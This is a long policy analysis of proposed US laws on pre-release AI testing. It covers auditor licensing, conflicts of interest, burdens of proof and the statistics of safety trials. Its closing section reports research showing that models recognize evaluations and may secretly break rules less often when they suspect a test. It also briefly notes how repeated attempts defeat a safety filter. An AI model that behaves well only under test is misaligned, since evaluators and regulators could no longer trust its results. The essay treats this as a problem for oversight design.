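1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the licensing rules.
2. An applicant submits a plan. It describes the benchmarks and other methods the applicant would use to judge a developer's precautions, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. It also lists any subcontractors and the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work.
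3. The under secretary decides, with advice from expert panels on particular catastrophic risks. To grant a license, the official must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation.
4. Each developer in the top tier hires a licensed IVO.

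The third step uses the word "ensure", but no set of benchmarks can ensure that a model is safe, so an official who took the word literally could not license anyone. An applicant could meet a standard of "reasonably likely to detect inadequate mitigation".

The duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the first license goes to an organization with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for deciding applications, so if the under secretary never issued a license, the duty would never begin. Even a slower start could matter. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the rules would be due by December 28. If the first license followed on June 1, 2028, companies would have until June 1, 2029 to hire an IVO. The developer in the earlier example, whose auditor found a biological danger in March 2029, might not have had an auditor yet. Congress could prevent such delays by having CAISI assess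 the largest developers itself if no IVO is available within, say, 18 months of enactment.

### Losing a license

The under secretary must revoke a license on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified do not reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation.
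- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the act.

As an exception to the rule about failed models, an IVO keeps its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the model failed because the developer did not act. This encourages IVOs to report problems, though perhaps too many. An IVO that recommends 60 corrections in every report is better protected than one that recommends only the three that matter, but the developer learns less from its reports. The licensing rules could require IVOs to rank the recommendations in each report by the danger they address.

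Revocation is also a severe penalty in a market with only about five clients. If one of three IVOs worked for two of those clients, revoking its license would leave both without an auditor, and the bill gives them no time to find another. The under secretary might well avoid making the finding. A fine, or a temporary ban on taking new clients, would be easier to impose.

### What the examiners get to see

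The three kinds of examiner answer different questions and see different information. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that FRONTIER's middle-tier auditors do not need an IVO license.

| | Energy Department, S. 2938 | IVO, July FRONTIER text | Middle-tier auditor, July FRONTIER text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How dangerous is the model? | Are the company's precautions adequate? | Did the company follow its own framework? |
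| Who chooses the examiner | Congress | The developer, from licensed organizations | The developer |
| Access | Code, training data, weights and design details on request | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Similar access, but the company can restrict note-taking and copying |
| How often | As the department decides | At least every six months | Every year |
| Who gets the full report first | The department writes it | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time | The developer |

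The IVO has broad access on paper. A developer may impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The report goes to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot hold it back and negotiate over the findings.

However, the bill does not require an IVO to run any tests on a model. An IVO assesses the framework, the company's governance and its handling of the risks it detects, and could do much of this by reading the company's own test results. The Commerce Department could require more in its rules on minimum standards for assessments. Unless it does, the developer may still be the only one who has tried to get the model to do something dangerous.

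The statute should require hands-on testing and specify the access it needs, including to the version that will go on sale and not just the kind of preview Green-Lowe complained about. The word "systems" might not cover a version of the model without its safeguards. Testers need that version to measure what a thief or a determined user could get out of the model. The bill also gives an IVO no minimum period with a model before release, while the Warner bill gives 21 days.

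If an IVO learns between regular reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days assessing whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. The developer then has seven days to explain its response, and the IVO has another seven to judge it. This process is useful when a model turns out to have an ability nobody noticed, but the IVO first has to learn of it. The bill does not require the developer to tell its IVO about new test results unless the IVO asks.

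FRONTIER's rules for the middle tier contain a contradiction that a drafter should fix. One clause has the developer send the Commerce Department a redacted copy of the auditor's report and lets officials see only a redacted version. Another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the department an unredacted copy. The second rule is better, because a company that hides a weakness from the public for security reasons has no similar reason to hide it from the regulator.

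### When the developer picks and pays its auditor

An IVO has to be independent of the AI industry, but all its clients are AI companies. FRONTIER leaves most of this problem to the Commerce Department, which must write conflict-of-interest rules. IVOs would have to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

Oddly, the statute's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter for the auditors of middle-tier developers than for IVOs, whose role is more important. A middle-tier developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The section on IVOs contains neither ban. The Commerce Department would probably adopt both by rule, but it could later remove them, so Congress should copy them into the IVO section.

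Neither ban prevents a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year in profit from a client that will leave if it gets a harsh report, and the IVO's license is worth $100 million in future profit. Going easy on the client for a year pays unless it raises the chance of losing the license by more than ten percentage points. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient auditor might go unnoticed for years. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but an IVO with two clients would lose about half its income if one left.

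In Gujarat, India, certain factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment that compared this system with a reformed one. In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, while other engineers rechecked some of the readings. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more.

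Under the old system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and their factories polluted less. Since the economists changed several things at once, the result does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. An AI auditor's judgment is harder to recheck than a factory's emissions, which makes it easier for a biased auditor to escape notice, so if anything the choice of auditor should matter more for AI.

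The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which could work much like the fund in Gujarat. Congress could require each top-tier developer to pay into a pool and let the Commerce Department assign the IVOs. Random assignment among three organizations is simple, but the department would have to exclude any with a conflict of interest and might want a specialist for a particular model.

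Congress chose a milder remedy for accounting after Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit. Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect their work. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a company that dismisses its auditor must promptly disclose the dismissal and any serious disagreement between them. FRONTIER has no such rule for a developer that replaces its IVO. The rule would be easy to add and would help reveal when a developer is shopping for a lenient IVO.

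Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under FRONTIER starts too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years. It does not explicitly require a developer to record why it went ahead with a release when its own engineers had doubts, and an auditor who arrives three months later may have trouble finding out.

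FRONTIER lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This could serve the same purpose as the rechecks in Gujarat if a different IVO did the work. The wording arguably allows that, but an explicit right to choose the second IVO would be safer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

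### Protection from lawsuits

FRONTIER would make a licensed IVO immune from most claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed, whereas investors can sue an accounting firm over a bad audit. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's own willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

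Some protection is reasonable, because an IVO with two clients could not pay for a $5 billion disaster and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. But the immunity is broader than that problem justifies. If an IVO knowingly hid a flaw and the model then destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not recover anything from the IVO. The bill also sets no fine for an IVO that lies in a report, though the IVO would lose its license and could be prosecuted under the general law against false statements to the government. Congress could cap an IVO's liability at a few times its annual fees and remove the cap for any willful misconduct.

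These details matter more in bills that can keep a model off the market. Trahan published a summary of her revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Under that bill's power to block a model, or MONITOR's approval requirement, an unfavorable report could harm a developer far more than under the July text, so the developer would have more reason to look for a lenient IVO. If Congress lets developers choose their auditors under any bill, it should do so where the report has the least effect on release.

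### Staff and money

Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, CAISI would have certified the IVOs and received their audits, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and also evaluated American and foreign models itself. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* calls CAISI the government's technical authority on frontier AI under the draft. ArcaMax reported that the draft authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2029, in addition to the fees from IVO licenses. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

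Even so, $100 million a year would be almost seven times the $15 million budget that Third Way considered too small. At the $500,000 per evaluator assumed earlier, $15 million would pay for 30 people and $100 million for 200, if the agency spent the money on nothing else.

The number of evaluators the government needs depends on the kind of testing. If five companies each released four important models a year, and a team of 12 tested each model for three weeks, the work would take 720 person-weeks, or 16 evaluators working 45 weeks a year. CAISI's present budget could cover this if releases were evenly spaced. But if four companies finished models in the same three weeks, the agency would need 48 evaluators or some companies would have to wait. A permanent team of 12 at each of the five companies, as SAFE might require, would take 60 people and cost $30 million a year. That is double CAISI's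 present budget but well within the budget in the June draft.

The July bill dropped this arrangement and gave the licensing of IVOs to the new under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that Congress would still have to set up and fund that office, and expects it to have fewer resources than CAISI would have had and to start out unprepared. FRONTIER charges large developers a fee, but it would cover only the cost of administering their registration. The office would need other money to read IVO reports, check IVOs' methods and prepare an emergency order.

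Private testing has an advantage here because developers pay for it directly. An IVO team of 20 at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about 0.6% of the average yearly revenue of a company that had just entered FRONTIER's top tier. The government could raise the same money without letting companies choose their examiners. Drug companies already pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviewers, and Congress could charge the largest AI developers similar fees. The fees should depend on a company's size or number of models and never on the outcome, so the agency does not lose money when it blocks a release.

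### The dispute over which agency should test

Stan reported that the main fight in the Senate talks of September 2026 was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz later told reporters that he would like a role for "independent judges", which suggests that he was more open to private bodies. He also chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, so giving the testing to another department could reduce his committee's influence over it.

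The bills have proposed three agencies to do the government's testing. The Commerce Department already has CAISI and its testing agreements with the leading companies, but it is also charged with promoting American business. The Energy Department has nuclear expertise, classified facilities and computers, but less experience with commercial software releases. The National Security Agency, which the Warner bill would use, is very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. But it also breaks into foreign systems as part of its work, so companies and their customers might worry about what it would do with a model's weights or a flaw it found.

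Giving each agency a mandatory test would be the worst compromise. If Commerce, Energy and the NSA each took 21 days and worked one after another, a company could wait nine weeks to release a model, and three agencies would hold copies of weights that foreign spies want to steal. Congress could make CAISI responsible for the whole evaluation and its deadline, and require Energy and the NSA to lend it experts and classified facilities on request. The weights could stay on the company's secure machines for most tests. Only the classified tests would need a government site, and CAISI could run those at the same time as the others.

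## Setting the standard of safety and the burden of proof

A testing law has to set which results are good enough for release, whichever agency or auditor tests the model. It needs a standard of safety, such as a limit on how much a model may help an amateur make a weapon. It also needs a burden of proof, the rule on who must show that the model is safe or dangerous and who loses if the evidence is unclear. In an American criminal trial, the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so a doubtful case ends in an acquittal. In most civil cases, the person who sues only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false. A testing law also needs a default outcome in case the agency misses its deadline to respond.

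### S. 2938 has no pass mark

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, allows a developer that takes part in the Energy Department's program to deploy its model whatever risks the department reports. The bill has no score that a model must reach, no deadline for a decision and no appeal. If the department reported that a model was very good at designing pathogens, the developer could still release it immediately without breaking this law. The headline of Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) therefore overstates the bill's force. Nextgov's summary below the headline is more accurate because it mentions only a duty to participate.

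If the model later helped someone start an epidemic, victims could still use an unclassified report in court as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A developer that thinks the report is wrong therefore has a reason to contest it, but the bill provides no way to do so.

The bill's sponsors deferred setting the standard that AI systems must meet. Within 360 days, the department must give Congress a plan that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on test results. MIRI, a research institute that warns against building superintelligence, welcomes the plan in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* as a push for Congress to act. But the department may take 90 days to open the program, which would leave about nine months to collect the evidence, and Congress would then have to pass a second law.

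Senator Warner's bill has no pass mark either. The National Security Agency would get a model before release, but according to King & Spalding, the agency would only share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions". A company that withheld its model would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk. That is a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938.

### Permits and federal standards

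Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 act, the applicant has to persuade the agency, so mixed evidence may lead to a refusal even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Appeals can seek a stricter decision as well as a more lenient one, because a second official can challenge decisions that are not cautious enough.

The Center for AI Policy's 2025 act bases permits on a private auditor's finding that the developer has adequate safeguards. This standard focuses on the developer's precautions rather than the model's abilities, which is sensible when a capable model has good safeguards. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether safeguards are adequate if one accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other only 0.01%.

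MONITOR's approval requirement settles the default outcome, because a model stays off the market until the regulator says yes. It does not by itself settle how the regulator should treat weak evidence. Compare two possible instructions:

- Approve the model unless the evidence shows an unreasonable risk.
- Approve the model only if the developer shows that the risk is negligible.

Both wordings are licensing rules, but an inconclusive test leads to approval under the first and refusal under the second. A sponsor who wants to be cautious has to choose the second explicitly.

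The same choice arises under SAFE, which would combine federal safety standards with a power to block models. A standard for biological risk might bar a model from raising novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by more than five percentage points. If a trial is too small and noisy to show whether the increase is above or below five points, the model fails when the developer has the burden of proof and passes when the government has it. Representative Maloy's comment that companies should show they have done their homework points toward putting the burden on developers. The sponsors also promise "due process", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. They use a different test for emergency orders, a "serious and immediate danger", so officials could need less evidence to block a new model than to halt one already in use.

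In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for mandatory, binding and enforceable standards set by the government. They argued that tech companies had repeatedly shown they could not be trusted to make their own safety rules. Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers FRONTIER because it does not write detailed technical standards into law and can adapt as models and methods change. His objection to fixed standards is strong against a pass mark in a statute, which Congress might not update for a decade, but weaker against SAFE, whose sponsors also want rules that adapt as the technology changes.

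### A duty of care

As Stan described it, the duty of care in the September Senate talks referred to a company's "goal of preventing catastrophic risks". This is a weak standard if a court takes the word "goal" literally, because a company can sincerely aim to prevent a disaster and still choose useless safeguards. Courts usually ask whether a company took reasonable care, and the person suing normally has to prove that it did not.

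In 1947, the federal judge Learned Hand suggested a rough formula for reasonable care. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it could prevent multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that harm. Suppose a filter on biology questions costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion epidemic from 1% to 0.5%. The filter would prevent an expected $500 million of harm, so a company that skipped it would have trouble defending the decision.

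A duty of care alone lets a company release a model while the evidence is unclear and argue about it afterward. For a catastrophe this is often too late, because the victims may be dead and few companies could pay $100 billion in damages. The senators' proposed power to block unsafe models would have helped fill this gap, although a company could still have released its model if officials did nothing. Stan reported that the senators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

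### How FRONTIER weighs benefits against catastrophe

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a model has acceptable precautions if they ensure that its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both (text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). IVOs apply this test to the largest developers.

The natural way to apply it is to multiply the harm by its probability. If the benefits are worth *B* and a catastrophe costing *H* has a probability *p*, the model passes when

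*p* × *H* < *B*, or *p* < *B* ÷ *H*

With $4 billion of benefit and a possible $100 billion harm, the model passes only if the chance of that harm is below 4%.

| Estimated chance of the harm | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | Passes by $3.9 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | Passes by $3 billion |
| 4% | $4 billion | Fails, because the benefits only equal the risk |
| 10% | $10 billion | Fails by $6 billion |

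Three experts could easily estimate the probability of an event that has never happened at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The model would pass comfortably on the middle estimate, pass narrowly on the average of 3.7%, and fail on the highest. The bill does not tell an IVO which to use. Its requirement that precautions "ensure" a favorable balance suggests a cautious estimate, but an IVO that wants to keep a client can defend using the middle one.

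The bill's definition of a catastrophe covers both casualties and property losses, but the bill also doesn't say what dollar value to put on a death. The US Transportation Department has valued each prevented death at about $13 million when assessing safety rules. Suppose an epidemic would kill 10,000 people and cause $10 billion in other losses. An IVO that counted only the other losses would accept up to a 40% probability of the epidemic. Counting each death at $13 million brings the total harm to $140 billion and lowers the limit to 2.9%.

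If the epidemic could kill a million people, the deaths alone would be valued at $13 trillion, and the limit would be about 0.03%. The 0.1% estimate that passed easily in the table would fail. For human extinction, the same method gives a limit of about one in 26 million, and no laboratory test can show that a risk is that small. An IVO might have to fail every model if it counted extinction, but it could also leave extinction out by judging it not "foreseeable and material."

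The bill should also require an IVO to compare benefits and expected harm over the same period. A 2% annual chance of the $100 billion harm becomes a 9.6% chance over five years. The model passes if the IVO compares one year's benefits of $4 billion with one year's expected harm of $2 billion, or five years of both. It fails if the IVO compares one year's benefits with five years' expected harm of $9.6 billion.

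Congress should also say which benefits count, and whose. The bill refers to the benefits "of a frontier model", which seems to include everything the model does, even if customers could get most of it elsewhere. If only added benefits counted, a new model that does little more than a rival's might be credited with only $200 million of value, and the limit on the probability of the same $100 billion harm would fall from 4% to 0.2%. The bill also lets customers' gains offset deaths, even though many of the people at risk would never use the model.

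Even with perfect estimates, a careless developer can pass the test. A model with $4 billion of benefits and a 1% chance of the $100 billion harm passes without the $20 million filter, even though the filter would prevent $500 million of expected harm. A second condition would fix this by also requiring the developer to take every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Congress could also set an upper limit on the chance of mass death that applies however large the commercial benefits are.

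An IVO that finds a model fails the balancing test can only recommend corrections unless a catastrophe is imminent, so the test does not decide whether a company may release the model. Developers in the middle tier are not subject to the test and set their own risk thresholds in their safety frameworks. One company's framework could allow release unless testing proves a danger, while another's could forbid release until testing rules the danger out. The Commerce Department could require each framework to say what the company will do with an inconclusive result.

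### When the government has to prove the danger

FRONTIER reverses the burden of proof for emergency orders. At a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The developer must also receive all the information the Secretary relied on, so it can answer the case against its model.

The bill does not define "adequate". It might mean that the danger is more likely than not, or only that a sensible official could believe the danger exists. The Secretary also has to prove only a risk, so a 2% chance of a $100 billion harm could be enough. Because the standard does not count benefits, a model with $4 billion of benefits and that 2% risk could still be subject to an emergency order, even though it would satisfy the IVO's test.

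It is also unclear how soon the harm must be expected. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A Secretary could argue that a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if an attack is years away. A court might reject this argument because it would make the word "imminent" meaningless. Congress could avoid the dispute by covering harms that could begin before ordinary audits and corrections would finish.

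The hearing takes place before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses, so the government decides its own case. A judge may later set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the company must show that the Secretary ignored important evidence or reasoned badly, and a judge who would have decided differently may still have to uphold the order.

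The district court in Washington must set a schedule within ten days of the company's suit. Either side can appeal to the federal appeals court there within 30 days of the judgment, and both courts must move as fast as they can. A company cannot wait to raise its objections until the government sues to enforce a final order, because the court may not reconsider the order's validity in an enforcement suit. The bill has no procedure for challenging a decision not to issue an order.

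Both provisional and final orders expire unless the Secretary acts, so inaction usually favors the company. But if the Secretary ignores the 14-day deadline on a request to lift an order, the bill provides no remedy, and the order stays in force until it expires. The bill does not specify who must prove that a danger has passed. It could require the Secretary to lift an order after 14 days unless the evidence still supports it.

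### One ambiguous test under each proposal

Suppose 40 novices attempt a laboratory step required to make a pathogen, using a harmless substitute. Seven of the 20 who have the model's help succeed, compared with four of the 20 who don't. The success rate rises from 20% to 35%, but if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still appear by chance about 24% of the time. The true effect might range from a small hindrance to a very large boost. The table shows what this result would mean under each proposal.

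| Proposal | Who has to show what | After the ambiguous trial | If officials never respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Developer shows that it is taking part | Developer may release the model | Developer can probably release it |
| Warner bill | Developer gives the NSA access | Developer may release it after 21 days and can ignore the guidance | Same |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Applicant scores well enough on the agency's factors | Refusal is likely unless other factors outweigh the result | Model waits |
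| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Auditor and federal office accept the safeguards | Office can ask for stronger safeguards | Model waits |
| MONITOR | Developer gets approval | Regulator can withhold approval | Model waits |
| SAFE | Model meets federal standards | Depends on how the standard treats doubt; Secretary may block | Release does not need approval, but government testing has to come first |
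| Senate talks | Company takes care; government judges whether a model is unsafe | Company decides unless the government blocks release | Company may release it |
| FRONTIER, July text | Developer follows its framework; IVO weighs benefits and risks for the largest | Company decides under its framework | Company may release it |
| FRONTIER emergency order | Secretary shows adequate evidence of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary might justify a short order but would need more evidence to keep it | Order expires |
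| FRONTIER, November revision | Government decides whether a model is dangerous enough to block | Company may release it unless the government acts | Company may release it |

An IVO applying FRONTIER's balancing test would have to turn the trial into a probability. Suppose it believes that the chance of the $100 billion harm is 10% if the model really helps novices and 0.1% if it does not. If *q* is the probability that the model really helps, the overall chance of harm is

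10% × *q* + 0.1% × (1 − *q*)

This reaches the 4% limit when *q* is about 39%. An IVO that estimated a 30% chance that the model helps would pass it, while one that estimated 50% would fail it, and both could defend their estimates with results from the same 40 novices.

The developer could also argue that the test found no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. FRONTIER covers help with a biological weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", and the developer might say that a rival's chatbot already gives the same advice. Another clause excludes information only if people can find it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Congress should use that wording in both places, because otherwise the release of one dangerous model could make it harder to act against the next.

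### The costs of the two mistakes

The example also shows what each mistake costs. If the model is harmless, blocking it loses $4 billion of benefits and avoids only $100 million of expected harm, a net loss of $3.9 billion. If it is dangerous, releasing it causes $10 billion of expected harm for $4 billion of benefits, a net loss of $6 billion. Blocking is therefore the better choice when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

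3.9 ÷ (3.9 + 6) ≈ 39%

If officials think the chance of danger is 45% and the government has to show that danger is more likely than not, the company may release the model, at an expected net loss of about $555 million. If they think the chance is 30% and the developer has to provide clear and convincing evidence of safety, which lawyers sometimes equate with about 75% certainty, the model stays blocked and the public loses an expected $930 million. The strength of the required proof can matter more than who has to provide it. If both sides have the same evidence and the test is whether danger is more likely than safety, who bears the burden matters only when the two are equally likely.

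The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have better access to the evidence. A developer has the model, the training records and the engineers who built it. It also profits from release, while others may bear the harm. If the government has to prove the danger, the developer also has a reason to run fewer or weaker tests, since each test might produce evidence against it. FRONTIER reduces this problem for the largest developers by letting the Commerce Department order extra assessments, but that power does not cover smaller ones.

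The problem with this argument is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe against every user and every prompt. One of the IVO model's originators concedes in a Washington Examiner article that testers still cannot say when they have done enough. A regulator could always ask for one more experiment, and an official who disliked a company could refuse its model without giving the real reason. Large companies could pay for years of extra tests more easily than smaller competitors. Supporters of putting the burden on developers can answer much of this by listing the required tests in advance, so that a company must produce specific evidence instead of proving safety in general.

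People who would put the burden of proof on the government usually point to the harm that delay causes. Officials will be blamed if they approve a model that helps start an epidemic, but they are unlikely to be blamed for blocking one that would have helped find a vaccine, because the people who die without the vaccine will never know the model could have helped. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious, and having to justify each refusal works against that. It also makes it harder to use a safety law for political or commercial purposes.

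But this argument has less force when a mistake is irreversible. A regulator that wrongly blocks a model can approve it next month, with some benefits lost, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot get them back. The argument also depends on the government finding the danger in time, which is doubtful if the company controls access to the model and officials see it only a few weeks before release.

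A law can divide the burden of proof between the developer and officials. It could require the developer to produce specified test results before release, and block the model by default if the developer did not. Once the developer had produced them, officials could have to justify a refusal within a deadline. If the results were ambiguous, the law could allow one delay for a larger trial. If the $4 billion is a year's benefits, delaying a harmless model by 60 days forgoes about $640 million in benefits. If the larger trial would settle whether the model is dangerous, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 10%, compared with the 39% needed to justify blocking the model for the year.

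FRONTIER reflects similar reasoning. It allows a 45-day order on a preliminary determination but requires a full finding for a longer one. A release law could do the same for models that stay on the company's own servers. For open weights, the developer should keep the burden of proof after the delay, because a later order could not correct a mistake.

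## Writing a testing law before the tests are reliable

Delaying a release for a larger trial is useful only if the trial can settle whether the model is safe. In late 2026, tests can reveal some of a model's dangers but cannot show that it is safe. Anyone drafting a testing law now has to decide how the law should treat weak evidence and how it will change as the tests improve.

### What the largest biology trial could measure

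The largest public experiment on whether AI helps amateurs with risky biology took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other half had only the internet.

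Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, although chance could explain that gap. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The result offers some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

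If a federal standard had barred any model that raised novices' success rate by more than five percentage points, a regulator could not have told from the trial whether the models met it. On a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a nine-point drop to a six-point rise. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11.6%, the trial would have needed about 560 people in each group, more than seven times as many as it had.

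Time is also a problem. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the paper came out almost six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and the researchers added them to it. The Warner bill gives the National Security Agency 21 days with a model. Even the 60 days that the Center for AI Policy's 2024 act allowed for a permit would barely cover the laboratory work.

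A law therefore cannot require a trial like this before every release, but it could fund one every year to check whether faster tests predict its results. The models in this trial came from companies whose systems already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, yet most novices who used the trial's models failed. A regulator who relied only on the written tests would probably have overestimated the danger.

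Hong and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because users are getting more skilled and newer biology tools make fewer errors. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A tester who asks a model a question only once may get an unrepresentative answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

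These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Most of the errors also involved pictures. But the difference between the two scores matters for any safety test.

A model's best result matters most when testing for a dangerous ability. If a model produces a working cyberattack on one try in ten, a criminal can keep asking until one works. Safeguards need to work consistently. Suppose a filter blocks 97% of attempts to get forbidden advice, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. With 100 attempts, it is about 95%. Real attackers may do better because they can learn from each refusal.

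The two kinds of test therefore need different scoring rules, and a pass mark means little without the number of attempts. The text of S. 2938 comes close to addressing this by requiring testers to match or exceed the techniques people are likely to use in the real world to get around a model's safeguards. The Energy Department would still have to decide how many attempts that means.

### What a clean record proves

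Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and it never does anything dangerous. If the true chance of a failure on each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves plausible. For large *n*, the answer is very close to

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

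| Runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 in 7 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Three million runs are affordable if each is a short question that a computer can mark, since at 10 cents each they cost $300,000. If a specialist needs half an hour to judge each answer, the judging takes 1.5 million hours, or 750 years of full-time work. If each run takes an AI agent a day, a laboratory running 10,000 copies at once needs 300 days. A single failure during testing raises the number of runs required to about 4.7 million.

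Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day. This is tolerable if a failure means a rude reply, but not if it means a usable recipe for a pathogen.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the model will encounter after release. A tester learns much less from a thousand rewordings of one question than from a thousand different questions, and customers will connect the model to tools and data that the tester never tried. A statute that required proof of a very low failure rate would therefore demand evidence that no current test can provide for most serious risks. Drafters can instead ask for a stated number of runs on a stated range of tasks, and for the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out.

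### Models that recognize a test

The arithmetic gets much worse if a model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Suppose a model recognizes some tests and always behaves well in them. If *u* is the share of tests it fails to recognize, only those tests are informative, and the limit on its failure rate in real use becomes

3 ÷ (*u* × *n*)

If the model recognizes 99% of the tests, three million clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000. If it recognizes all of them, the runs provide no evidence about that rate. The tester also does not know *u* and cannot safely rely on the model to report it.

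Models could already tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both tests and real use. The best model they reported, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if it saw one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

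A model's ability to recognize a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that it does in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Making the models more aware of this reduced covert actions, and making them less aware increased them. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognizing the tests.

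The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often told tests apart from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

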